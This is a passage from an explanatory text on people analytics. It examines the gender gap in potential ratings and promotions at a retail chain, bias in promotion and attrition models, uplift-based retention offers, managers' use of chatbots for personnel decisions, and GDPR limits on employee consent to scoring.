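### Nine boxes at a retail chain

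The most detailed evidence on what may influence such labels concerns ratings made by people. Benson and colleagues studied 29,809 management-track employees at the chain in the United States between 2011 and 2015. Women made up 56 percent of entry-level workers, 48 percent of department managers, 35 percent of store managers and 14 percent of district managers.

Once a year, supervisors placed each of their subordinates on a nine-box grid, a common tool for planning who will fill senior posts. They rated performance and potential separately as low, medium or high. The performance rating was based on past results, such as whether a store manager's departments had met their sales targets. The potential rating was a forecast of what the person could contribute, and supervisors had little formal guidance on how to judge it. When a post fell vacant, the manager filling it would often ask HR for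 a list of people with strong ratings. The potential rating was thus a kind of promotion score, produced by a supervisor instead of software. Employees did not see their own ratings.

Women received higher performance ratings than men. They were 7.4 percent more likely to get the top rating and 21 percent less likely to get the lowest. But they received lower ratings for potential, where they were 12 percent more likely to get the lowest rating and 28 percent less likely to get the highest.

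Potential counted for more than performance. The table shows the share of men and women in each box who were promoted in a year, and comes from the *Supplemental Appendix for “Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2025).

| | Low performance | Medium performance | High performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| High potential | New hires only | Men 21%, women 25% | Men 35%, women 33% |
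| Medium potential | Men 7%, women 4% | Men 17%, women 15% | Men 25%, women 25% |
| Low potential | Men 3%, women 3% | Men 9%, women 8% | Men 8%, women 6% |

Excellent performers with low potential were less likely to be promoted than middling performers with medium potential, and no more likely than middling performers with low potential. Excellent performers with low potential, whom HR people sometimes call "workhorses", made up 16 percent of the women and 12 percent of the men.

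The chain promoted 12.6 percent of men a year and 11.0 percent of women, a gap of 1.64 percentage points. Among men and women with the same potential rating, the gap was 0.77 points, so differences in potential ratings account for 53 percent of the overall gap. Among people matched on performance, age, length of service, race and location, those differences account for 33 percent of the gap that remains. The abstract of *Data and Code for: “Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2025) gives the share as about half.

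### Were the potential ratings right?

Women's later performance did not justify their lower potential ratings. Benson and colleagues followed employees for another year and found that, among people who had started with the same performance and potential ratings, women's next performance rating was 0.03 points higher than men's on the three-point scale. That difference is small, about 6 percent of a standard deviation, but accurate forecasts should have left no difference. In the same annual review, supervisors again gave women lower potential ratings than men who had started with the same ratings.

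An average can't show whether the chain promoted the wrong people, because it includes outstanding employees whom any company would promote. A better test is to compare the men and women who were only just promoted. If women have to meet a higher standard, the women who barely meet it should perform better afterwards than the men who barely meet theirs.

To find these people, the economists relied on differences in the number of openings from year to year. For each employee, they calculated the promotion rate for the same job title in the same year at the company's other locations. A high rate elsewhere doesn't reflect the employee's own merit, but it makes promotion more likely. The marginal employees are those who are promoted only when openings are plentiful.

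Marginal women later scored 0.034 points above the norm for their new job and year, and marginal men scored 0.018 points below it. Benson and colleagues conclude that the chain could have had better managers by promoting more women. But the standard errors in the 2025 appendix are 0.027 for women and 0.021 for men, so the gap between their scores is about 1.5 times its standard error and could be due to chance. The finding about average performance is much firmer because it rests on several hundred thousand monthly records.

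Women left less often than men, so if supervisors also marked women down because they expected more of them to leave, they were wrong. The economists counted employees as passed over when a teammate under the same manager was promoted instead. Being passed over raised men's rate of leaving by 32 percent of the baseline and women's by 12 percent.

For three of the years, the chain used its own version of an attrition score, rating each employee's "risk of loss" as low, medium or high. The ratings had some predictive value. Of the employees rated low risk, 20.5 percent left within a year, compared with 34.7 percent of those rated high risk. Men received higher risk ratings than women with the same performance and potential. A high risk rating was followed by higher potential ratings, more promotions and higher pay, but not by better performance. Benson and colleagues call this strategic retention,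 and it suggests that the company promoted some men partly to stop them leaving. A promotion model trained on these decisions could learn to favour the employees who seemed most likely to leave.

However, risk ratings explained only 12 to 14 percent of the gap in potential. The pattern may also be specific to this company, since a national survey of full-time managers in the same years found that men and women left at almost the same rate.

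### Other explanations of the gap

Some women may have turned down promotions that would have meant moving or working longer hours. This probably explains much of the gap for jobs in another state, where women were 62 percent less likely than average to be promoted and potential ratings accounted for only 12 percent of the difference. But 90 percent of promotions were within the same state, where the gap was 10 percent and potential ratings accounted for 77 percent of it. The gaps also persisted among employees over 50, who are less likely to have small children.

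Leave is a weaker explanation. Women took about 0.05 months more leave a year than men. To justify the gap, supervisors would have had to expect women to take about four extra months, judging by how past leave was related to potential ratings.

Supervisors seem unlikely to have inflated women's performance ratings out of kindness, because employees never see the ratings. The ratings can also be checked against sales figures for the 1,062 employees who had both at some point in their time at the company. The women in this group did better against their sales targets than the men by just under a tenth, and had higher performance ratings but lower potential ratings.

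The gap also appeared among people at the same job level, among people with the same manager, and in units where women made up between 30 and 50 percent of staff, so it doesn't come only from men and women doing different jobs.

The remaining mechanism the economists propose is stereotyping, since supervisors may find it harder to imagine a woman in charge. The gap in potential ratings was wider in counties where fewer managers were women, which fits that idea but doesn't prove it, because such counties differ in other ways. Benson and colleagues also cite an experiment by Player and colleagues (2019), in which people predicted greater leadership potential for men than for women with otherwise identical CVs.

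A harder objection to answer is that some supervisors may have understood "potential" as the chance of reaching the very top in twenty years, which five years of data can't test. The economists reply that the ratings were mostly for deciding who should run a department, and that such a forecast would be little use for that.

The pattern was different at a multinational wholesaler, where Kordsmeyer, Godehardt and colleagues (2026) studied 20,199 employees for *Gender Differences in Performance and Development Potential and Resulting Impacts on Promotions*. Men had slightly higher ratings for both performance and potential, but the researchers describe the differences as small to negligible. The ratings were related to promotion in much the same way for both sexes. So the retail chain's combination of better performance and lower potential ratings is not a general rule for women. Lower potential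 ratings for women do appear elsewhere, though. *Her Opportunities* (Lewis, 2025) reprints the abstract of a study by Joyce He, Jon Jachimowicz and Celia Moore, who found that men were more likely to be designated high potential, partly because evaluators responded differently to men and women who expressed passion for their work.

### What a model would learn from these ratings

Benson and colleagues did not build a promotion score for the chain to use, so what follows is an inference from their figures.

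A simple model could use only the two ratings and give each employee the past promotion rate for their box. A woman with high performance and low potential would score about 7 percent, and a man with medium performance and medium potential about 16 percent. The model would be well calibrated and would not use gender, but it would still rank her well below him because a supervisor had rated her potential as low.

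Averaged over everyone, the two ratings would carry roughly 0.7 of the gap's 1.64 points into the scores. Adding ordinary personnel data would carry over more of the gap, because women at the chain tended to be older and to have served longer, and both were associated with fewer promotions. A model that used the ratings, age, length of service and race, but not gender, would reproduce about two-thirds of the gap.

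The gap between men and women also depends on how the employer uses the ratings. The chain promoted women at 87 percent of the rate for men. If it had shortlisted everyone rated as having high potential, women would have made the list at 72 percent of the men's rate.

Ignoring the potential rating would also discard information about future performance. Among employees with the same current performance, those rated high in potential later received better performance ratings than those rated low. Benson and colleagues estimated that if the company ignored both potential and gender, the promotion gap would shrink from 1.6 points to 0.6, but the expected later performance of the people promoted would fall slightly, from 2.29 to 2.28. If the company instead raised the potential rating by one step for women with top performance, the gap would disappear and expected performance would rise to 2.31.

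These are tiny changes on a three-point scale. The economists do not recommend the adjustment as a policy, because supervisors who knew about it could give women lower ratings in advance. But it is evidence that a promotion rule can be fairer without choosing worse managers.

### A simulation with the bias built in

Jaramillo and colleagues examined what happens when a model learns from promotions that favour men. They drew samples with known gender gaps in promotion rates from a public dataset of 54,808 employees, which has features such as department, region, education, training, age and gender. In one sample, 65 percent of the men and 35 percent of the women had been promoted, so the women's rate was 54 percent of the men's.

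The researchers then had their software produce many versions of a small neural network by repeatedly changing its weights, rather than the single model most software would produce. For each version they calculated the accuracy, the ratio of women's predicted promotion rate to men's, and the same ratio for younger and older staff. They sorted the versions into a grid by the two ratios and kept the most accurate one in each cell. An employer can use such a grid to see how much accuracy it would lose by choosing a model with a smaller gap between groups. The researchers counted a model as fair if both ratios were between 0.8 and 1.25, a range based on a rule of thumb in American employment law.

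| Sample | Women's promotion rate as a share of men's | Most accurate model | Most accurate fair model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | 100% | 127%, accuracy 65.5% | 84%, accuracy 64.4% |
| Men favoured | 54% | 24%, accuracy 68.8% | 83%, accuracy 64.8% |
| Men favoured, twice as many men | 52% | 26%, accuracy 68.9% | 82%, accuracy 64.6% |

In the second sample, the most accurate model amplified the bias. Women were actually promoted at 54 percent of men's rate, but the model predicted promotion for them at only 24 percent of men's rate. This is probably because yes-or-no predictions exaggerate small differences. If gender were the only thing known about these employees, the most accurate rule would be to predict promotion for every man and for no woman. That rule would be right 65 percent of the time, and the best model was less than four percentage points more accurate.

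The fair model was 64.8 percent accurate, slightly worse than a rule that promotes every man and no woman. Accuracy here means agreement with decisions that favoured men, so a fairer model is bound to lose some of it. If some of the women the model picked deserved a promotion they never got, part of the four-point drop in accuracy comes from unfair labels rather than mistakes by the model.

The simulation can't show how large that part is. The researchers built the data by choosing which records to keep, taking more promoted men and fewer promoted women, without changing anyone's outcome, so nothing in the data identifies a woman whom a manager wrongly refused to promote. They also measured accuracy on the same records they used to fit the models, so the trade-off might look different with new employees.

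The sample in the first row of the table had no gap between men and women, but the most accurate model favoured women by 27 percent. A model one point less accurate favoured men instead. When many models are about equally accurate, choosing one on accuracy alone means that how it treats each group is largely a matter of luck.

Checking one trait at a time can also miss a severe bias. In another sample, two-thirds of young men and older women had been promoted, but only one-third of older men and young women. A model that picked all the young men and older women and nobody else would be 67 percent accurate. Its ratios for gender and age would both be a perfect 1, even though it would never pick a young woman.

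### Small gaps and unfair decisions

Most tests that employers run on their models treat the recorded outcome as correct. The same is true of the gaps in error rates that Narayanan used to compare AutoML tools, which HR managers can also use for promotion decisions. When the outcome is a promotion, a thoroughly unfair system can pass such tests.

Suppose a company has 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 100 of each deserve promotion. Its managers promote all 100 of the deserving men but only 50 of the deserving women. Judged against those decisions, a model that reproduces them exactly has a true positive rate of 100 percent, a false positive rate of zero and perfect precision for both sexes. There is no gap between men and women on any of these measures, even though the model passes over half of the deserving women.

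A test for demographic parity would show a gap if the model picked 10 percent of men and 5 percent of women. The gap wouldn't show that the model was unfair, because a company where a smaller share of women were qualified could have the same figures. To tell unfairness from a difference in qualifications, the employer needs evidence from outside the promotion record, such as sales results or later performance.

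Checking promotion scores for bias also requires knowing which group each employee belongs to, such as their gender or race. Qin and colleagues note that many studies of employee data do not discuss gender or racial diversity, which makes it hard to check their predictions about careers or performance for bias.

### The case for using a model

Relying on managers' judgement would not avoid these problems, because managers produced the biased ratings. Jaramillo and colleagues argue that people vary widely in how they apply the same guidelines and can be as biased as an algorithm, while a model is easier to test because it behaves consistently. An employer can run a model on last year's staff with and without the potential rating and count who moves up the list when it is removed. The same test doesn't work on a supervisor, who would remember the first rating when asked to rate the same woman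 again.

Consistency also has a drawback, because a biased model affects every team that uses it, not just one team as a biased supervisor would. The advantage of a model is real only if somebody runs the tests and changes the model when it fails.

In *Women are less likely than men to be promoted*, Danielle Li, one of the three economists, says companies should define what they mean by potential and track how people with each rating later perform. Similarly, a model could be trained to predict who will perform well a year after promotion, instead of who will be promoted. Training would then no longer reward the model for copying a committee's preferences.

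Performance ratings are also opinions, so training a model to predict them instead of promotions may only replace one supervisor's bias with another's. Sales figures and similar results are better where they exist, but many management jobs have no such clear measure.

### Performance seen only for the promoted

An employer that trains a model on later performance has a further problem, because it knows how people perform as managers only if it made them managers. It lacks that information for everyone it passed over, which at the retail chain was around 88 percent of staff in a given year.

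Managers choose whom to promote, so the people missing from the data are not a random sample. Suppose 100 women have high performance and low potential ratings, and the company promotes six of them, as the chain did. Their managers presumably chose those six for a reason that isn't in the personnel file, perhaps that they had run a store well during a crisis. If five of the six succeed, a model trained only on promoted employees will estimate that women with this record succeed 83 percent of the time. The other 94 might do equally well or much worse, and the data can't show which.

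If women have to meet a higher standard for promotion, the error could favour them. The women who were promoted would be unusually strong, so the model's predictions for other women would be too high. Benson and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own estimates of what fairer promotion rules would achieve. Some of those estimates used only people who had been promoted, so they may overstate how well additional women would have done. The others used everyone, but judged many employees by their performance in the jobs they already had.

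Studying people who were promoted only when openings were plentiful can reduce the problem, because they resemble those who just missed out. But this method requires a large employer with years of records, and even with almost 9,000 promotions the result was imprecise. A smaller company could learn more by letting people with low scores cover for absent managers, or by drawing lots between candidates it can't otherwise separate. Either would give it some evidence about employees whom its managers or model would have passed over.

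## What managers do with a score

A manager may have a list of staff ranked by attrition score but only enough money for one retention offer. Giving it to the person at the top may not be the best use of the money, because the score estimates how likely each person is to leave, not how much an offer would change that. The person most likely to leave may also be the hardest to persuade to stay.

### Whom an offer would keep

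Suppose employee A has a 60 percent chance of leaving within a year. She wants to retrain as a teacher, so a pay rise would only reduce her chance of leaving to 58 percent. Employee B has a 30 percent chance of leaving. He likes his job but is struggling with his rent, and the same pay rise would reduce his chance to 15 percent. The score ranks A first, though the pay rise would reduce B's chance of leaving by far more.

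The treatment effect of an action is the change it causes in an employee's chance of leaving:

Treatment effect = chance of leaving with the offer − chance of leaving without it

A $2,000 payment would lower the chance of resigning by 2 percentage points for A and 15 for B. An employer that paid 100 people like A would spend $200,000 to prevent two resignations, or $100,000 for each. The same money would prevent 15 resignations among 100 people like B, at about $13,000 each.

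An attrition model can't show how much a retention offer would change a person's chance of leaving, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the offer. Past offers are a poor guide too, because managers often give raises to people who have threatened to leave. The people who got raises may therefore have left more often than the rest, even if every raise helped.

An experiment avoids this problem. The employer makes the offer to a randomly chosen half of a group of similar employees and compares how many in each half leave. Because chance decided who got the offer, the difference is a fair estimate of the average treatment effect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting B's drop from 30 to 15 percent, by the usual statistical standard, the employer would need about 120 people in each half. For A's drop from 60 to 58 percent, it would need about 9,500. Many employers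 could therefore detect an effect as large as B's, but few could detect one as small as A's.

With more data, analysts can build an uplift model, which predicts the treatment effect from a person's features. In the simplest kind, they train one model on people who got the offer and another on people who did not, then subtract the second model's prediction from the first's.

Most of the evidence for this approach comes from marketing. *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"* (Grewal, 2019) describes Eva Ascarza's research with field data from a wireless provider and a membership organisation. In simulations with both datasets, contacting the customers with the largest treatment effects prevented more departures than contacting those at the highest risk.

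Contacting the people most likely to leave can backfire. *Segment Discovery* (2024) reports an experiment that sent a retention message to randomly chosen customers. The message made almost no difference to customers who were likely to stay, but those who were less likely to stay tended to leave more often if they got it.

The experiment's main result is less believable. Messaging only the 6.5 percent of customers an uplift model picked supposedly raised retention by 3.9 percent compared with messaging nobody. If 80 percent of customers would have stayed anyway, the message must have raised the chosen customers' chance of staying by about 48 percentage points, which is a large effect for a message. *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025) gives nearly identical figures, apparently from the same experiment, so it isn't independent support.

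Unlike customers, employees also talk to each other. If one employee learns that a colleague got a raise because he was easier to persuade to stay, she may leave sooner. In *The effectiveness of employee retention through an uplift modeling approach*, Rombaut and Guerry (2020) set out a procedure for testing which retention measures work for which employees, an approach they said was new to HR analytics.

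### HP's and IBM's savings

In HP's sales compensation team of about 300 people, turnover fell from 20 percent in some regions to 15 percent and was still falling, according to the INFORMS article. HP attributed part of the drop to its scores, but the article compares the team's turnover only with its own earlier turnover.

Even if the whole team had started at 20 percent, this would be a fall from 60 leavers a year to 45. A fall that large would happen by chance about one time in 20. If HP chose the team because its turnover was unusually high, turnover would probably have dropped somewhat anyway, because unusually high figures tend to fall back. A change in pay or in the local job market could also have lowered it. To rule out these explanations, HP would have needed to compare the team with similar teams whose managers did not get the scores.

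Such a comparison would still not show that the scores helped, because managers may keep more people simply by trying to. In a randomised trial described in *Middle Managers, Personnel Turnover, and Performance*, the chief executive of a retail chain asked some store managers to "do what they can" to reduce resignations. The quit rate in their stores fell by a fifth to a quarter without any scores. HP's fall from 20 to 15 percent was also a drop of a quarter.

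The effect in the retail chain lasted nine months, faded, and came back after a reminder. The managers spent more time on their staff and less on customer service, and sales did not change. A good test of attrition scores would therefore give some managers the scores, ask others to reduce resignations without the scores, and leave the rest alone.

HP's $300 million was a potential saving, but IBM claimed to have already saved that amount. Ginni Rometty, who made the 95 percent accuracy claim, also said that IBM's attrition tool had helped the company save $300 million by retaining employees, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM's 'predictive attrition program' can identify employees about to quit*. The article gives no comparison group and doesn't explain how IBM calculated the saving or whether it subtracted the cost of any raises.

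An employer can easily get a large number this way. Suppose a tool flags 1,000 people, half of whom are going to resign, and the employer gives all 1,000 a raise that changes nobody's mind. The 500 who were going to stay anyway still do. If the employer counts each of them as a saving of $50,000, it will report that it saved $25 million. IBM may have been more careful, but without a comparison group its claim is weak evidence that the tool helped it keep anybody.

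### Conversations at a spa chain

Wu and Liu (2021), in *Managerial Attention, Employee Attrition, and Productivity*, ran the closest test of whether it helps to direct managers to the employees most likely to leave. Their six-month experiment covered 157 stores of a Chinese spa chain where about 13 percent of workers left every month. In two groups of stores, middle managers got a weekly list of workers and had to talk privately with each for 15 to 20 minutes, to offer care and support. In the first group, the list named the workers with the lowest scores in that week's mood survey, who were also more likely to leave. In the second, a computer picked the names at random. A third group carried on as before.

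The managers did not know how the researchers chose the names, and the workers did not know there was a list. Managers in the two groups held similar numbers of conversations, of similar quality.

| | Conversations with unhappy workers | Conversations with random workers |
|---|---|---|
| Change in monthly attrition | −0.81 points (6.2%) | −1.61 points (12.3%) |
| Could the change be chance? | Yes | Unlikely |
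| Rise in job satisfaction | 0.19 standard deviations | 0.10 standard deviations |
| Rise in ratings of managers | 0.14 standard deviations | 0.22 standard deviations |

Wu and Liu conclude that random conversations worked better. That may be right, but the table is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The gap between the two groups is 0.8 points, about the same as the effect of talking to unhappy workers, and that effect could itself be due to chance. The experiment does show that directing managers to the people at highest risk had no clear advantage over picking names at random.

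The researchers attribute this to the conclusions workers draw from whom a manager talks to. A manager who only approaches people when they are struggling may seem to care more about the team's results than about them. To test this, the researchers later asked 4,031 people why a manager might start a conversation. When the question described a manager who talks to people at random, 55 percent said the manager genuinely cared, compared with 47 percent when it described one who talks to people when they are down or unproductive. The difference is modest, and respondents were judging an imagined manager.

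Talking to the unhappy workers did reduce stress and improve mental health in those stores, while talking to randomly chosen workers changed neither. An employer that cares about its staff's wellbeing as well as turnover might reasonably prefer the targeted conversations.

The lists came from a mood survey rather than a trained model, and managers offered conversation rather than money. An attrition score might identify people the survey misses, such as a contented employee who is about to get a better offer. Workers would have the same reason to be suspicious if they noticed that their manager only took an interest in people who might leave.

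### How a flag can do harm

A manager who sees Dana flagged as likely to leave may decide that training her is a waste of money. If she then leaves because she is learning nothing, the flag will have helped cause her resignation. *Predicting Turnover Without Crossing the Line*, an HR Insider article for Canadian employers, warns, without giving data, that managers may keep flagged employees off long-term projects and treat them as less committed, which makes them more likely to leave.

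There is good evidence that a similar process occurs without scores. In *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2016) studied cashiers in French grocery stores whose managers had taken a test of unconscious bias. The study covered new cashiers on six-month trials at 34 outlets (NBER, *Managers' Bias and Workers' Job Performance*, 2017). When minority cashiers worked with biased managers, they were absent more often, left work earlier or arrived later, and scanned items more slowly. On days with unbiased managers, they did better than their majority colleagues. The likely reason for the difference is that biased managers interacted less with minority cashiers, who made less effort in return.

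*Pygmalion in the Pipeline* links low expectations to resignations, using four rounds of surveys of 228 employers and employees. Leaders tended to see new hires from racial minorities as less capable than white new hires. When those employees were also poorly supervised, they lost confidence, saw less of a future at the company, and left. Surveys can't rule out other causes, but an attrition flag could plausibly lower a manager's expectations in the same way.

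Managers may give raises to the employees with the best outside offers. Choosing employees by treatment effect, meaning how much a raise reduces their chance of leaving, would not prevent this and could make it worse. A raise hardly changes whether an employee who can't move will stay, but it may make a large difference for a colleague who hears from recruiters every week. In the closest documented case, a retail chain that Benson and colleagues studied, employees with a high "risk of loss" rating later received more promotions and higher pay.

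An employer cutting jobs could also use attrition scores to choose whom to dismiss. A manager might think it kinder to dismiss people who were going to leave anyway, or might consider them disloyal. Warnings about this danger rest mostly on what employers could do, not on known cases. Employers may even save money by waiting for these people to resign, because a person who resigns usually gets no severance pay.

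Employees who know what goes into the score may try to change it. Dana might update her LinkedIn profile to look as though she is job hunting if flagged staff get raises, or put off an update she needs for other reasons if flagged staff lose training. This too is an argument from incentives.

### What the outcomes teach the model

A model can look better when managers use it badly. Suppose it flags 100 people, 40 of whom would leave if nobody did anything. If managers stop training the flagged employees and another 15 leave as a result, the model's precision, the share of flagged employees who leave, rises from 40 to 55 percent. If managers instead give them raises that persuade 30 of the 40 to stay, precision falls to 10 percent, and the 30 who stayed because of the raises are recorded as false alarms. An employer that judged the model by its precision would therefore choose withholding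 training over giving raises.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves a more general version of this for medicine. Doctors can harm a group of patients by acting on a model's predictions, and the worse outcomes don't count against the model, which still ranks patients well. The paper also shows that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for their decisions, because using it changed nothing. For employers, this means that if people with scores of 40 percent still leave 40 percent of the time, managers' responses have not helped overall. (Some managers may have helped while others did harm.)

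The next version of the model learns from these outcomes. After a year of successful raises, the records contain many people who had waited three years for a raise, got one because of their score, and stayed. The new model may learn that a long wait doesn't make employees more likely to leave. The next employee who has waited three years then gets a low score, and her manager doesn't offer her a raise.

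The INFORMS article raises the same difficulty about predicting crime, asking how anyone can verify that a prevented crime would have happened. An employer can partly answer this question for resignations by recording what managers did for each flagged employee, and by choosing at random who gets an offer when there isn't enough money for everyone. Those who miss out show what would have happened without the offer, and random selection leaves them no worse off as a group.

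### Google's promotion model

Google's engineers rejected a promotion model for a reason that had little to do with its accuracy. Prasad Setty, who founded the company's People Analytics team, initially wanted to base every decision about staff on data. Promotions for engineers seemed a good place to start. Committees of senior engineers met every six months to review hundreds of nominations.

Setty's team built a model from past promotion files. Setty says in SHRM's *In First Person*, an interview published in 2024, that the model could decide 30 percent of the files without a committee and match the committee's decision 90 percent of the time. Quartz reported that it had also worked consistently over several promotion rounds. The analysts hoped to save the committees a third of their work.

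The senior engineers hated Google's promotion model. Setty recalls one objection as "I don't want to hide behind a black box" when an engineer asks why she was not promoted. Google never used the model to decide promotions. The senior engineers did want to know which factors mattered most, so they could train new committee members.

In a round with 1,000 files, the model would have decided 300, and about 30 of those decisions would have differed from the committee's. Whether that is good depends on how many of the 300 people committees promoted and how often two committees would disagree about the same file, neither of which Setty mentions. If committees had promoted nine in ten of the 300, a rule that promoted all of them would have matched just as often. If two committees reading the same file would disagree one time in ten, the model was about as consistent as they were.

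Google's engineers wanted to be responsible for the decision and able to defend it to the person concerned, so their "black box" complaint was not simply about secrecy. The model was an equation, which Setty showed in a talk, and they could presumably have followed it. An engineer who wasn't in the room may not know how a committee reached its decision either, but she can ask its members what they were thinking, and they can admit that they missed something.

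Setty came to believe that people analytics should assist human decisions, not replace them. He points out that even the best models in the social sciences explain only about 30 percent of the variation between people. That is a good reason not to let a model decide alone, though it doesn't show that committees do better.

### How employees judge decisions by software

The engineers at Google made the decisions themselves. People subject to algorithmic decisions often dislike them too, depending on the kind of decision. Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, asked people online to read about decisions made by either a manager or an algorithm. Participants judged the two equally fair when assigning and scheduling work, but thought the algorithm less fair and less trustworthy when hiring and evaluating people, partly because they thought it lacked intuition and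 could not make subjective judgements.

*When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) reports four laboratory experiments with 798 people in all and a randomised experiment with 1,654 people in an organisation. Participants considered a personnel decision less fair when an algorithm made it than when a person made the identical decision. They assumed that the algorithm had used less accurate information, because it could not take account of their circumstances or of qualities that are hard to quantify.

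That assumption is often reasonable. An attrition model that uses three features doesn't account for Dana turning down a raise in exchange for a shorter week. But a manager may ignore such things too, and preferring a human decision could protect an unfair manager. At the retail chain, women might well have trusted their supervisors' judgement more than a model, without knowing that the supervisors were underrating their potential.

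Employees who feel that a process is unfair may leave because of it, even if they are mistaken, so their perceptions matter to the employer. But we can't tell from those perceptions whether the process is unfair.

### Whether reviewers catch wrong scores

Employers often promise that a person will check the model's output before anyone acts on it. How much this protects employees depends on whether the reviewer can recognise a wrong score.

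*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports an online experiment in which people predicted how criminal defendants would behave if released before trial. Even when participants saw a risk model's prediction, their own predictions were less accurate than the model's. They were also poor at judging how accurate their own predictions and the model's had been, and they used the model in ways that raised their risk estimates for black defendants and lowered them for white ones. People who review a model's predictions in this way can add errors as well as remove them.

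In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff at a child-abuse hotline who used a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. Because of a technical fault, some of the scores on their screens were wrong. The staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

This was not a randomised experiment, and neither study concerned employees, but the difference between them is still instructive. The hotline staff were experienced and had their own information about each call, while the people in the online experiment had only a short description of a stranger. Dana's manager is more like the hotline staff. He may know that she has just bought a flat near the office and that her score of 43 percent is probably too high. A senior manager who sees only a list of names and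 scores would not know this, and HP gave its scores to a few high-level managers.

The manager's knowledge helps only if he uses it fairly. He may override a high score for an employee he likes and accept the same score for one he doesn't. An employer can check for this by recording each override with a reason and later comparing how often the score and the manager were right.

### Asking a chatbot

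A manager without an attrition or promotion model can now describe an employee to a chatbot and ask what to do.

Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired* reports a survey of 1,342 American managers in June 2025. About six in ten used AI for decisions about their direct reports. Of those, 78 percent used it to decide on raises, 77 percent on promotions, 66 percent on layoffs and 64 percent on dismissals. ChatGPT was the main tool for 53 percent of the managers who used AI at work. Just over a fifth of those who used AI to manage people often or always let it make decisions without human input. Only about a third had received formal training in using it ethically to manage people.

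Nearly all of the managers said they would step in if they disagreed with the AI. That is less reassuring about the fifth who often let it decide, because managers can't disagree with it about a case they haven't considered themselves.

These figures are probably too high for managers in general. Resume Builder, a commercial website, used an online panel and excluded managers with household incomes under $75,000. "Using AI to determine raises" could mean anything from asking about typical salaries to letting ChatGPT pick a number. *Survey of Managers Highlights the Widespread Use and Potential Risks* (2025), written by employment lawyers for Law and the Workplace, begins its discussion with "If a recent survey is to be believed".

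In October 2026, TechRadar's *How would you feel if AI wrote your performance review?* reported that 33 percent of 1,000 managers surveyed by Headway had used AI to write feedback or prepare a performance review. In a similar survey a year before, 41 percent had used it to draft or revise reviews. In the earlier Resume Builder survey, about 56 percent of all managers surveyed used AI to assess performance. The questions differ too much for these figures to show a trend.

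A chatbot's advice is harder to check than an attrition score. An employer can compare last year's scores with who left, but it can't check conversations it doesn't know about. The advice also depends on what the manager types. If he writes that an employee has seemed distracted since the spring but leaves out that she got a new manager then, the chatbot can't take that change into account. He may think he has a second opinion when the chatbot has mostly repeated his own.

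AI can also prompt HR staff to question a manager's decision. According to The Global Recruiter's *Workers Passed Over for Promotion Reconsidered After AI Use* (2026), the HR software company HiBob found that AI informed 51 percent of promotion decisions, 50 percent of pay rises and 42 percent of redundancies. Of the HR professionals who used it to review decisions about people, 57 percent said it had led them to reconsider someone passed over for promotion. Almost three-quarters had used it to challenge a manager's proposal.

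HiBob sells software to HR departments, so it has an interest in this result. Reconsidering an employee does not always lead to promoting her, although 40 percent reported a more favourable final decision on promotion after such a review. A second reading of the file by a colleague might have helped some of those employees just as much. To find out what the AI added, an employer could send half of its rejected candidates' files to a reviewer with AI and half to a reviewer without it, then compare how the people promoted after each review perform in their new jobs.

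## Why an employee's consent is weak, and what can replace it

An employer could ask each employee for permission before scoring her. HP did not, and most of its staff never knew they had scores. Asking would have been more respectful, but it would have given them only limited protection. An employee who needs her job can rarely refuse freely, and even if she refuses, her employer may be able to predict her plans without her data.

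Consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. To be valid, it must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explains the requirements in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). An employer that wanted to score its staff would struggle to meet most of these conditions.

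### A free choice

The EDPB doubts that employees can consent freely, because they are likely to fear what will happen if they refuse. It holds that the legal ground for most uses of data at work "cannot and should not be the consent of the employees". Its predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, reached the same conclusion in a 2017 opinion on data processing at work, and accepted exceptions only where "no consequences at all" follow from agreeing or refusing.

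One such exception in the guidelines involves a crew filming in part of an office. The employer asks the people who sit there whether they mind appearing in the background, and gives anyone who minds an equivalent desk elsewhere during filming.

Attrition scoring has no obvious equivalent of the desk. If flagged employees get retention bonuses, Dana gives up her chance of one by refusing to be scored. If managers withhold training from flagged employees, she risks missing out on it by agreeing. The employer could remove these consequences by never acting on the scores, but then it would have no reason to calculate them.

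The guidelines allow some incentives for consent. For example, a shopper who stops sharing her preferences with a fashion retailer may lose her personalised discounts and go back to the general ones. But Dana can't change jobs as easily as that shopper can change retailers, and even if her employer calls the bonus an incentive, it would have to prove that her choice was free.

Employers can be fined for wrongly relying on consent. Greece's data protection authority fined the accountancy firm PwC €150,000 over its handling of employees' data, according to Birketts' *Greek Data Protection Authority fines PwC over unlawful processing of employee data*. The authority found that consent was the wrong legal ground and that PwC had given employees the false impression that it was relying on their agreement.

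### A specific purpose and enough information

When Dana gave her employer her address and bank details, she did not agree to an attrition score. The EDPB requires consent for each specific purpose, partly to prevent what it calls function creep, the gradual expansion of how an organisation uses data it already has. A form that asked Dana to accept "HR analytics" would probably be too vague. If the employer wanted to use her data both to plan recruitment and to decide who gets a bonus, it would have to let her accept one and refuse the other.

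Consent must also be informed. At a minimum, the employer has to tell Dana who is responsible for the data, what kinds of data it will use and for what purpose, and that she can withdraw her consent. Where relevant, it must also explain automated decisions and the risks of sending the data abroad.

Dana could read all of this and still not know what her data would reveal. At Ashford and St. Peter's, nobody could have told staff in advance that living more than five miles away would raise their predicted chance of leaving, because the researchers learned this from the model. An employer can explain a model after building it, but next year's version may produce a different prediction from the same address.

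Employers also get the simpler requirements wrong. AKD's *Litigation Chamber rules on validity of employee consent under GDPR* describes a Belgian case in which a hospital asked its employees to sign a consent form. The regulator accepted that they had chosen freely, since they had nothing to gain or lose, and that the form stated a single clear purpose. But it found that the consent was not informed, because the form did not mention the right to withdraw it.

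### Taking consent back

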